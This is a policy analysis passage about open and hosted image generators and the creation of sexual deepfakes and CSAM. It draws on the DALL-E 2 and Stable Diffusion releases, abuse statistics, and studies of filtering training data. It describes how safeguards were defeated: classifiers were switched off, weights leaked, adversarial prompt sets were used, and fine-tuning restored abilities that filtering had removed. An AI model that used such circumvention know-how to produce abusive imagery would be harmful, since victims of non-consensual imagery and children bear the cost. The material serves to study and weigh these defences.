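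Openness also helps scientists, who can look inside an open model, study behaviour that a hosted service would filter out, and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that some research also requires the training data, that open models do little about the concentration of chip-making in a few companies, and that nobody has measured most of the economic benefits.

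Generators that can make sexual images also have legitimate uses. Kamachee and colleagues note that adults can use them consensually, and that this takes the same or nearly the same abilities as making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In some countries, the law would probably protect even an undressing tool used with the subject's consent.

The best reply is that most of these benefits do not depend on nudity. Someone who illustrates children's books or studies how a network represents colour loses little if an open model cannot draw naked people. Kamachee and colleagues take this view and do not ask developers to stop publishing powerful open models.

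Withholding then harms a smaller group, including adult performers, figure artists and researchers who study sexual content. Some of them could restore the ability by fine-tuning, but so could people who intend abuse. A hosted service that checked ages and consent might meet many of their needs, but it would again let a company decide what adults may create, which advocates of openness want to avoid.

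### Punishing the user and leaving the tool alone

People use cameras for voyeurism, and most societies punish voyeurs but still allow the sale of cameras. By the same reasoning, the law should punish anyone who makes or shares a sexual deepfake and should not restrict the generator. American copyright law offers a precedent in the case of Sony's Betamax video recorder. As the National Academies explain, the Supreme Court held that a company may sell copying equipment "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

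A general image generator would easily pass a test like that. A service that exists to undress people in photographs without their knowledge would have a much weaker case. The precedent concerns what a company may lawfully sell, so it is not an argument against a company choosing to withhold its generator.

Laws aimed at users can work. Smith's memo for the Hudson Institute reports that a French law that had the authorities trace illegal downloaders raised iTunes music sales by 22–25%. In Sweden, music sales rose by 36% in the six months after a law made it easier to pursue pirates. The effect in Sweden then faded, and few cases reached the courts, which suggests that such laws work only while people expect enforcement.

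People can make sexual deepfakes in private and share them anonymously or through encrypted messages, so Kapoor and colleagues doubt that laws against making and sharing them will be very effective. Prosecution also comes after the image exists, and the victim may never learn who made it.

Lawmakers can target both users and developers. In April 2025 Arkansas enacted a law that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues object to holding developers responsible for everything that happens after release, because the developer of an open model cannot see or prevent what people do with it. Requiring developers to take reasonable care before release, for example by filtering the training data, largely avoids this objection.

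### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues try to make arguments about openness more precise by focusing on a model's marginal risk. If H(T) is the total harm that people do with the existing set of tools T, the marginal risk of adding a model m is H(T + m) − H(T). Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
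3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A new open model may add a great deal to people's ability to make sexual deepfakes if the alternative is Photoshop, but almost nothing if a similar open model came out a month earlier. The developer of the tenth such model can therefore truthfully say that releasing it made little difference, an excuse the first developer does not have.

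Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, which was about CSAM. For NCII they examined *A Revealing Picture*, a 2023 report by the research company Graphika, which found that sites offering fake nudes had tens of millions of visitors and attributed their growth to open models. It did not compare open models with closed ones or with older tools such as Photoshop. It also left out existing defences and did not discuss its assumptions. The report may still be right about the cause, but an increase in abuse after open models appeared does not show how much of the increase would have happened without them.

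When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps themselves, they concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" of NCII. Even before these models, a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. Open models also let people fine-tune a generator on a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with others who have no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues based their judgement on known incidents and did not estimate how many images open models added.

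Kapoor and colleagues do not recommend withholding image generators. They think stopping the spread of these models is generally not feasible, because many already run on a phone or laptop. They prefer action against sexual deepfakes and against models specially adapted to make them. They also point out that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so a developer could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish a model.

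### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments combine. Suppose 1,000 people would make sexual deepfakes if they had a convenient tool, of whom 800 are casual users and 200 are determined. If withholding the tool stops 80% of the casual users (640 people) and 5% of the determined ones (10 people), it stops 650 people, or 65% of would-be makers.

Now suppose another developer publishes an open copy 5 months into a 24-month period. From then on, withholding deters only 20% of casual users (160 people, or 16% of all users) and none of the determined ones. The average share stopped over the whole period is (5 × 65% + 19 × 16%) ÷ 24, or about 26%.

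Withholding looks much less effective when measured by the number of images. If each casual user makes one image and each determined user makes 20, the total without any restriction is 4,800. In the first five months, withholding stops 65% of the makers but prevents only 840 images (640 by casual users and 200 by determined ones), or 17.5% of the total. The effect on the number of victims may be different again. If each casual user targets one person and each determined user targets two, with no overlap, there would be 1,200 victims without any restriction.

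| Reduction in | Before the open copy | After the open copy | Average over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making images | 65% | 16% | 26% |
| Victims | 55% | 13% | 22% |
| Images | 17.5% | 3% | 6% |

One could call this policy a failure based on the number of images, or credit it with sparing more than a fifth of the victims.

If the open copy took 18 months to arrive instead of 5, the average share of makers stopped would rise from 26% to 53%. If it arrived after 5 months but half the casual users still gave up, the average would be 45%. Keeping the open copy inconvenient to use, for example by removing it from popular platforms, could therefore stop nearly as many makers as delaying it for another year.

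Replacing the invented numbers requires several kinds of evidence. Release histories can show how long an equivalent generator takes to appear and whether one developer's restraint affects the others. Studies of the people who make the images can estimate how many are casual users, how many images each one makes and how many people they target. Comparisons between models, and records from before and after a tool closed, can help show how many users give up. The hardest number to find is the share of casual users who still give up once an open copy exists, because people who never make an image rarely leave a trace.

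## The 2022 test case: DALL-E 2 was restricted and Stable Diffusion was not

In 2022, an open copy arrived slightly sooner than in the worked example, where it took 5 months. OpenAI published its paper on DALL-E 2 on 13 April and kept the model behind filters. On 22 August a London company, Stability AI, let anyone download a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion. Because the two companies made nearly opposite choices about similar technology within a few months, the case is closer to an experiment than most release histories. But both models built on some of the same earlier work, which makes it harder to say how far one release led to the other.

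### How OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2

OpenAI began restricting DALL-E 2 by filtering its training data. It reported building classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find sexual and violent pictures. It started with a few hundred examples per category and had people label the difficult cases. It set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a finished model something new than to make it forget something. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

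OpenAI checked the filters by training two versions of its earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit material on request, though OpenAI gave no figure for the difference. The filters also removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6%, possibly because pictures on the web sexualise women more often. OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

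In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). They advised the company to start with trusted users, and it did. About 400 people had access at first, including employees, board members, academics and artists. Everyone else joined a waiting list, which the company had dropped by late September.

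Users who got in met further limits, which OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* and Casper and colleagues describe:

- Filters refused prompts and uploaded pictures that seemed to break the rules, which banned sexual, violent and political images. Another filter checked the finished pictures.
- OpenAI used technical methods to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people.
- Software and staff watched for misuse, and the company suspended users who entered too many suspicious prompts.
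- OpenAI kept the weights, so nobody could run the model without these controls.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave the first figures on misuse in May, when users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05%, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, which is fewer than 15 in every 100,000. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be under 450 violations of every kind, sexual or not. But OpenAI had chosen these early users or admitted them gradually, and had asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces. The figures also leave out any violations its systems missed.

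By autumn many more people had access to DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues found posts by Reddit users who had tried to make pornography with it and failed, often losing their accounts. They knew of no clear success. Researchers later got some sexual images out of the model, as Kamachee and colleagues note, but no one has documented its use for NCII on any scale. Anyone who succeeded would have had good reason to keep quiet, but widespread abuse would probably have left traces, as it soon did with Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 therefore did well on the own-tool test, although OpenAI applied so many measures at once that nobody can tell which mattered most.

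### Stable Diffusion's short-lived gate

Stability AI also planned to release its model in stages. It let more than 10,000 testers use a hosted version, and they made 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. On 10 August it began giving the weights to researchers, who numbered just over a thousand according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The original licence allowed only research and forbade recipients to pass the weights on. Rombach and Esser (2022) later replaced it in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*.

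Someone leaked Stable Diffusion's weights a few days before the public release on 22 August. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reported that people used the leaked model to make nude pictures of celebrities before the official release. Meta's language model LLaMA also leaked in March 2023, although Meta had offered its weights only to researchers who accepted a licence, as Kapoor and colleagues recount. Sharing weights only with selected people fails if one recipient in a thousand breaks the rules, a risk that DALL-E 2 avoided because its first users never received the weights.

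Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards in the public version: a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and an adjustable classifier that removed unwanted images by default. In practice, users could switch the classifier off. DALL-E 2 had filters, and its model had also been trained on little sexual material, whereas Stable Diffusion's training images from the web included a substantial amount. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that Stability AI's testing, which involved ten thousand testers, had examined the risk of NCII.

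Stable Diffusion needed only 6.9 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary graphics card. In August, a column in the Taipei Times (2022) noted that Photoshop might still produce a better fake, but that Stable Diffusion was free and took much less skill. Anyone could keep generating pictures until one looked convincing.

Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion openly because he thought a handful of technology firms should not control AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Christoph Schuhmann, who founded the organisation behind the LAION datasets, gave a similar reason for making them public. For developers with this view, a rival's decision to keep a model closed is a reason to publish one, which is the opposite of the effect needed to pass the example test.

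At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made images of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues write that the misuse spread to private individuals in September, when DreamBooth arrived. Other tools altered part of an existing picture, and simple interfaces soon let people who could not program use all of these tools. By then, Reddit had banned several forums for AI-made pornography under its rules against NCII.

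Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, released version 1.5 in October 2022. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* reports that two years later, this version was still the most popular base model for making CSAM in the communities studied. It disappeared from Hugging Face around September 2024, after campaigners contacted some of the organisations involved, but other platforms continued to offer it.

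### The argument that OpenAI's safeguards failed

In an essay that autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew praised OpenAI's precautions as thorough and apparently successful on DALL-E 2 itself. They still concluded that the safeguards had failed, because an unsafe model of similar quality followed in under five months. In their view, a company is responsible for all the foreseeable consequences of a release, including the copies that others make.

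They thought OpenAI had helped Stability AI in two ways. DALL-E 2 proved that such a generator was possible, which made it easier for others to raise money for one, and OpenAI's paper explained many details of the method. Stability AI had confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main source of inspiration. They also found it odd that OpenAI's document on risks hardly mentioned imitators, since others had already copied its language model GPT-3.

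This last criticism goes a little too far, because OpenAI had evidently thought of the problem. Vox quotes a passage from the same document conceding that the demonstration "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". But OpenAI's filters, bans and waiting list applied only to its own model, so they could not address this problem.

Casper and colleagues proposed three conditions for releasing a model: limit what it can do, limit access to the model and the details of its training, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harm. They thought both generators failed the last condition because the only clear benefit was entertainment. They also advised researchers to curtail work on such abilities.

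Readers challenged the essay in its comments. One asked whether the same reasoning would have led people in the 1910s to give up film, which was both entertaining and useful for propaganda. The authors replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and asked what comparable uses an image generator would have. Another reader suggested replacing text-heavy slides with explanatory pictures. The authors liked the idea but thought a model trained on a much narrower set of images could do that with less risk.

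A comment on *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*, a second version of the essay, made a stronger case for the benefits of image generators. The commenter expected artists, game developers and interior designers to use the models extensively, and thought free ones would help people who could not afford a paid service. The essay underrates these benefits, though few of them depend on generating nudity.

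The reader who suggested the slides also raised the comparison with cameras, but took no position on deepfakes and wanted the drawbacks and benefits weighed properly. The authors agreed, and said they objected to companies releasing models without attempting this. Someone else wanted the law to forbid making sexual deepfakes, and compared image generators to gene editing. Governments restrict how gene editing is used but leave its development fairly free. One author had no objection in principle, but thought that developers still lacked the technical means to enforce such limits and should delay their most powerful models until they had them.

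The reader who brought up film also thought the real difficulty was coordination, because stopping every other developer would require intrusive control of the internet. The authors said they were not proposing a ban and accepted that generators capable of offensive images were probably inevitable, "but not this soon". They suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could put pressure on the first developers. It had already made Google change how YouTube handled children's data.

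This reader also complained that the essay did not measure the harm, and asked whether it amounted to something like 100 victims a year. The authors cited a 2019 study that found about 15,000 deepfakes online. That is a fair answer to a guess of 100, but the study counted deepfakes rather than people, and it predates both generators. Neither the reader nor the authors had a figure for what the new models had added.

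A reader who had used Stable Diffusion for a week found realistic deepfakes slow to make and thought Photoshop was probably easier. The authors replied that their main concern was simpler interfaces and the new tools for personalising the model. Events soon supported this concern, and Kamachee and colleagues later identified the same tools as the breakthrough that led to widespread abuse.

### What silence from OpenAI could have delayed

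Dates offer a partial check on the claim that DALL-E 2 led to Stable Diffusion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Rombach and colleagues publish latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion |
| March 2022 | LAION releases the dataset LAION-5B |
| April 2022 | OpenAI publishes the DALL-E 2 paper; a public demonstration of a latent diffusion model goes online |
| May 2022 | Google publishes the Imagen paper |
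| Summer 2022 | Stability AI trains Stable Diffusion |
| 10 August 2022 | Researchers begin to receive the weights, which leak within days |
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion to the public |
| September 2022 | DreamBooth makes it easy to add a private person's face |

Stable Diffusion's design did not come from DALL-E 2. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* already included a text-to-image model trained on LAION data. According to CompVis, the university research group that developed it, a version with 1.45 billion weights was available as a public demo in April 2022. Stability AI's interest also predated OpenAI's announcement, since the company had already helped pay for LAION-5B, according to Thorn.

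DALL-E 2 may have had more influence on the scale of the final training run. Stability AI trained its model for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 high-end processors, after OpenAI and Google had shown how good the results could be. In its launch announcement, Stability AI credited "insights" from DALL-E 2 and from Imagen, which Google had not released in any form.

According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, seven researchers spent two years developing OpenAI's system. Stable Diffusion followed in under five months, but it built on work that began before April.

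If OpenAI had said nothing, Google's paper would have provided similar proof a month later, unless Google published partly because OpenAI had. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues were eager to release DALL-E 2 because they saw others catching up. OpenAI's silence alone would therefore probably have delayed an open generator by only weeks or a few months. The delay might have been longer if Google had also said nothing, because a start-up would have had less to show the people paying for its computers.

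OpenAI's earlier openness probably helped Stability AI more than the DALL-E 2 paper did. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues say in *Latent Diffusion Models* that their code "builds heavily" on code OpenAI had published. According to CompVis, Stable Diffusion interprets prompts using CLIP, a model OpenAI had also published that links pictures with words. LAION used CLIP to filter its dataset too. A developer may already have published many of the components by the time it has a generator worth withholding. Keeping those components secret would have hindered a great deal of harmless research, and few people in 2021 would have connected them with sexual deepfakes.

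The DeepNude app is an earlier and smaller case. Its maker withdrew it in 2019 within a month of its release, far sooner than any law could have taken effect, but customers already had copies and kept sharing them. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, so users could not copy it. A rival needed its own researchers, data and computing cluster to build an equivalent, and even with much of the groundwork done, the public waited four months for one. Hosting a model from the start gains more time than withdrawing it later, though in 2022 four months was too short for most governments to pass a law.

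### Reports of abuse after 2022

Several counts of abuse rose steeply in the years after Stable Diffusion's release. The best-known count comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Kamachee and colleagues cite it along with figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online, and ActiveFence, a company that monitors online threats. These counts measure different things, and most concern children.

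| What was counted | Period | Change | One unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports involving generative AI to the US clearinghouse | 2023 to 2024 | 4,700 to 67,000 | A report about AI-made CSAM, or about another use of AI such as a grooming guide or nudify app |
| Realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation discovered | 2024 to 2025 | Up 26,362% | A video |
| Online threads about making NCII of private individuals | 2022 to 2023 | Up 400% | A discussion, whether or not anyone made an image |
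| Realistic AI-made CSAM as a share of the files Thorn sampled | June 2023 to a later update | Steady at about 1% | A file in a community dedicated to child sexual abuse |

The clearinghouse's figure rose roughly fourteenfold in a year, but it does not measure the number of images or children. A report might cover one picture or a large collection, and some involve no pictures. The total also grows when companies look harder for AI-made material or get better at recognising it, even if people make no more of it.

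The Internet Watch Foundation's percentage is so large partly because the foundation found very few such videos in 2024. If it had found 10, a 26,362% increase would bring the total to about 2,650. The change is still alarming, and the foundation says many of the videos show real, recognisable victims. But the increase came more than two years after Stable Diffusion's release, when video generators were improving quickly, so it is weak evidence about an image model from 2022.

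Thorn's figure barely changed while the others rose. In the communities it sampled, realistic AI-made images remained about 1% of the CSAM shared, although the proportion of AI-made images that looked realistic grew from 66% to 82.8%. The number of AI images could still have grown if the rest of the material grew too. The figure also leaves out teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates and never visit such a community.

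None of these counts can show that the release of Stable Diffusion caused the increase. The clearinghouse's figures begin in 2023, so it is impossible to tell from them whether reports were already rising before August 2022 or rose faster afterwards. Nudify services, other generators and public awareness all grew in the same period, and their effects cannot be separated from Stable Diffusion's.

Thorn's finding on Stable Diffusion 1.5 connects the model directly with CSAM. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL accounted for 42.4% of the AI-made nude images in its sample, nearly four years after the first release. People clearly used these models for a great deal of abuse, but some of them would have found another tool. Thorn is also cautious about "what would have happened", and thinks better precautions by the original developers would have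 had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had taken them too. The release is easiest to blame for abuse in the first months, when Stable Diffusion was one of the few generators of its quality that anyone could download and would-be users had fewer alternatives.

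## Models built without sexual images: usage comparisons and laboratory tests

In November 2022, three months after the public release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI published a second version. Anyone could again download the weights, but the company had removed sexual images from the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users an open model should not contain both children and sexual content. The company therefore had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", here meaning sexual content). Stability AI kept the images of children and tried to withhold one ability, generating sexual images, from an otherwise open model.

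If developers can reliably build models without sexual images, they avoid much of the dispute over openness. The evidence comes from counts of how people used filtered and unfiltered models, and from laboratory tests of how easily filtered models regain the ability to make sexual images.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues compared version 1 of Stable Diffusion, the filtered version 2, and SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They used data from Civitai, where hobbyists share pictures and fine-tuned variants of the original models. They counted sexual pictures by searching for three terms associated with nudity and adding up the results. They also compared the number of variants that had a sexual tag with the number that didn't. The last two rows of the table are derived from their figures.

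| | Version 1 | Version 2 (filtered) | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual content | 179,345+ | 128 | 300,000+ |
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants (implied) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| Sexual share of all variants (implied) | 33% | 17% | 41% |

Version 2 had fewer than one sexual search hit for every thousand with version 1. The real gap is probably larger, because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search and version 1 exceeded that limit on one of the three terms. However, a picture that matches two terms counts twice. The hits alone suggest that the filter worked almost perfectly, but the researchers gave no comparable figure for ordinary pictures, so we can't tell whether people avoided version 2 for sexual pictures or avoided it altogether.

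Version 1 had 37,075 sexual variants, or 0.49 for each non-sexual one, which means it had about 75,700 non-sexual variants. The same calculation gives about 930 for version 2. Non-sexual variants therefore fell about 81-fold between the two versions, while sexual ones fell about 199-fold. Most of the drop in the number of sexual variants reflects the fact that few people on Civitai adopted version 2 for any purpose.

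The mix of uses changed much less, by a factor of about 2.5 (0.49 ÷ 0.20). If version 2 had been as popular as version 1 but had kept its own ratio, it would have had about 15,100 sexual variants, 59% fewer than version 1. The actual drop was 99.5%. How much of that gap is due to the filter depends on why people stayed away from version 2.

### Why few people adopted version 2

Some users blamed the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote one on Reddit who wrote that people had abandoned version 2 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". Variants made for one version generally don't work with another, so hobbyists benefit from using the same version as everyone else. If those who wanted sexual images stayed with version 1, people who mostly made other pictures had a reason to stay too.

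The filter also made the model worse at drawing people in general. Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings, interiors and landscapes had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

The problem was partly that the company had set its filter too strictly. Its software gave each image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsuitable. According to Microsoft's model card for version 2.1, the developers first removed images above a limit of 0.1, which they called conservative. A limit that low also removes many harmless images that the software rates as only slightly likely to be unsuitable. After complaints, Stability AI trained the model further with a looser filter and released the result as version 2.1 within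 weeks. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* records 220,000 extra training steps with the limit at 0.98, which would allow an image with a score of 0.95. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content. The Civitai count combines the two releases, so "filtered" there covers both a very strict filter and a fairly permissive one.

Stability AI also made changes that had nothing to do with sexual images. It replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts. Mostaque said the old encoder, which came from OpenAI, was trained on data containing many celebrities and artists, unlike the new one. Fortune (2022) explained that this was why users could no longer easily request a celebrity or a particular artist's style. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, called version 2 "a very different model" in which many old prompting tricks had stopped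 working.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* reported that people were angriest about losing artists' names, rather than nudity. It said Stability AI had deleted the names from the captions, which Mostaque denied. Either way, the change could have driven away users who had no interest in sexual images. It could also have reduced celebrity deepfakes independently of the filter, because users who can't generate an actor by name have to add the likeness separately.

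Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model or its users' preferences may explain part of the pattern. They also infer from SDXL's heavy sexual use that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images after the backlash. That is plausible, but SDXL's technical report gives no details about such images, and a model that draws people better would attract more sexual use even without such training.

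The comparison is even weaker evidence about the total number of sexual deepfakes. Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, and many did, including people making CSAM in the communities Thorn studied. Version 2 may therefore have passed the own-tool test without reducing the number of victims by much.

The 186 sexual variants also don't show how hard it was to restore the model's ability to make sexual images. Mostaque had told critics that they could do this by fine-tuning, and compared the model to a pizza base that users could top as they liked. But few people had reason to try when they could simply download version 1. A filtered model with no unfiltered alternative would be a much better test.

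### The same prompts on both versions

Researchers can remove the effect of popularity from the comparison by giving both models the same prompts. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, did this with versions 1.4 and 2.1 while testing their own safeguard. They used three collections of prompts designed to elicit sexual images, made five images from each prompt, and asked four people to judge the results. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of its five images was unsafe.

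On prompts written by people, which are probably closest to what an ordinary user would type, the success rate fell only from 40% with version 1.4 to 32% with version 2.1. On two collections of prompts composed by software, it fell further, from 47% to 15% and from 85% to 21%. The filtered model was clearly less likely to produce sexual images, but it still could. Part of the improvement may come from the new text encoder, because prompts that software has tailored to one encoder may work less well with another.

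The fall from 40% to 32% in these results could hardly explain the 199-fold drop in sexual variants on Civitai by itself. But the test measured only whether an image was sexual. Hobbyists also care about how realistic and attractive it is, and version 2.1 may have done much worse in those respects.

The same researchers compared how well the two versions handled ordinary captions. Version 1.4 scored 23.4 and version 2.1 scored 23.5 on a standard measure of how closely a set of generated pictures resembles real ones, where lower is better. Filtering had not noticeably damaged the model for everyday scenes, at least after Stability AI loosened the filter. But the score is an average over many subjects, so faces and bodies, which users had complained about, could still have been worse.

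### Ten open video models

A more recent comparison covers video generators. Kamachee and colleagues asked which of the ten open-weight families whose disclosures they had examined people used disproportionately for sexual content. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups but could not get counts from most of them, so they used six Reddit forums (three for general AI art and three for sexual material), Civitai, and a site that archives models from Civitai.

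On Reddit, they counted the search results for each model's name. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the site's sexual-content filter on and off, and took the difference as the number of sexual ones. They also counted videos on Civitai, using three search terms to find the sexual ones. They then calculated each family's share of all the sexual results and its share of all the others. If a family's share of the sexual results is larger, people use it disproportionately for sexual content. The table shows the five families with the most notable results, listing their share of other content first and their share of sexual content second.

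| Model | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% → 40% | 41% → 62% | 91% → 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% → 46% | 9% → 8% | Not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% → 6% | 24% → 16% | 3% → 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11% → 0.5% | 3% → 6% | 6% → 1% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% → 0.2% | 14% → 0.7% | Not available |

Wan, made by Alibaba, is the only family with a larger share of the sexual results than of the other results on all three measures. For videos, the difference could only be small, because Wan accounted for 91% of the other videos. Even if it had generated every sexual video on the site, its share would have been only 1.1 times as large.

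The researchers also named Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, but the evidence for these is mixed. LTX-Video's share of sexual models on Civitai and the archive was more than twice its share of non-sexual models, but it had almost no sexual results on Reddit. Mochi 1 had modest ordinary use and very little sexual use, although its developer reported no filtering. A model can evidently be unpopular for sexual content without a filter, perhaps because it draws people badly or because nobody has made good variants of it.

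Wan, by contrast, is popular for sexual content even though Alibaba reported filtering its data. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filtering was not a strong safeguard. The two releases of Stable Diffusion 2 suggest a possible reason. A developer can truthfully report filtering its data whether it sets the limit at 0.1 or 0.98, but the results will be very different.

Users may also have restored the ability to make sexual content. Civitai hosts thousands of small add-ons that make video models better at it, and people have far more reason to make add-ons for a model they already like. Wan was the favourite for nearly every kind of video, while many users preferred Stable Diffusion 2's predecessor. If this explanation is right, filtering works much less well on popular models, where it matters most.

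For comparison, the researchers counted Reddit results for Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator, which allowed sexual content. Its ratio of sexual to other results was 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan. (The table gives Wan a ratio of about 2.5 on Reddit, so it evidently uses a different calculation.) The researchers collected these figures in November 2025, the month before X users began making sexualised images of women and girls with Grok in large numbers, so the low ratio did not rule out widespread misuse soon afterwards.

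All these counts measure abuse only indirectly. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not search for NCII itself. They assumed that a model's use for sexual content in general tracks its use for NCII. Much sexual content shows invented adults, and some is in a cartoon style, though the researchers saw no sign that any of the ten families was mainly used for cartoons. Civitai had also banned models of real people six months earlier, so the models most useful for deepfakes should have been missing from its results.

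The search results may also include unrelated posts, because "Cosmos" and "mochi" are ordinary words as well as names of models. The searches covered mainly English-language sites and left out anything people made in private. The study is reasonable evidence that hobbyists preferred Wan for sexual videos, but it doesn't estimate how many people Wan was used to harm, or what would have happened if Alibaba had filtered more strictly.

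### Removing children from the training data

To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers need two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Creţu and colleagues trained such pairs from scratch, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1. A developer that wants to prevent CSAM can remove either sexual images or images of children from the training data. They tested only the removal of images of children, partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. Because making CSAM would be illegal, they used a harmless substitute as the target, a picture of a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it requires the model to combine a child with something else.

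The researchers first tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding images of children in two collections of captioned pictures that people had labelled by hand. The best method, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the images of children in one collection but also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. At those rates, a developer filtering billions of pictures would leave millions of images of children in the data and discard much harmless material.

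The researchers then applied one filtering method to two full datasets, of about 2.3 million and 34 million images, and it removed more than a quarter of each. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered set, using the same settings and random numbers. Human raters then rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

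The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ reaches 95%. For the filtered models it was 12 with the smaller dataset and 9 with the larger one, and automatically improved prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. Needing 12 attempts means a little over a fifth of the pictures succeeded.

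The filter did make raters much less confident about the models' pictures, and the children in them looked about seven years older on average, often in their mid-teens. But a few extra attempts are a small obstacle when each takes seconds. The larger dataset also made the task easier despite the filter, which is discouraging for developers who train on far more data than either dataset contained.

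Further training removed most of the remaining protection. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on pictures of children, a user needed one more attempt than with the unfiltered model for the smaller dataset and no more for the larger one, though the children still looked two or three years older. When the researchers instead taught the models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, but this test used few pictures and five raters from their own team.

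That last result may not carry over to sexual deepfakes of adults. Teaching the model a particular child's appearance also restores what the filter removed. If a developer removes sexual images instead, photographs of a clothed person add that person's face but not the missing nudity. Someone would have to restore the nudity separately or find a variant where another user had already done so.

A better detector would not solve the problem of fine-tuning. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues picked a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompts alone never produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. Because the character's name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have influenced the results, the researchers repeated the test with the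 letters of the name scrambled, and 85 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning defeats any filter, but regard the extra work as a substantial barrier. The two groups mostly disagree about how much effort users will make. Creţu and colleagues consider people seeking CSAM, who already break the law and will share costs and wait days for a result. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up much sooner.

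Filtering also had side effects. The filtered models sometimes drew older women when asked for a mother, and the one trained on the larger dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had contained children. A more precise detector fixed some of these problems and caused others. Similarly, OpenAI's filter for sexual images removed more images of women than of men, and Stability AI's filtering for version 2 removed many images of people. A developer can avoid choosing which people to keep by removing all images of people, as OpenAI did for a version of GLIDE, but its researchers then could not get that model to draw people.

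### Models that resist retraining

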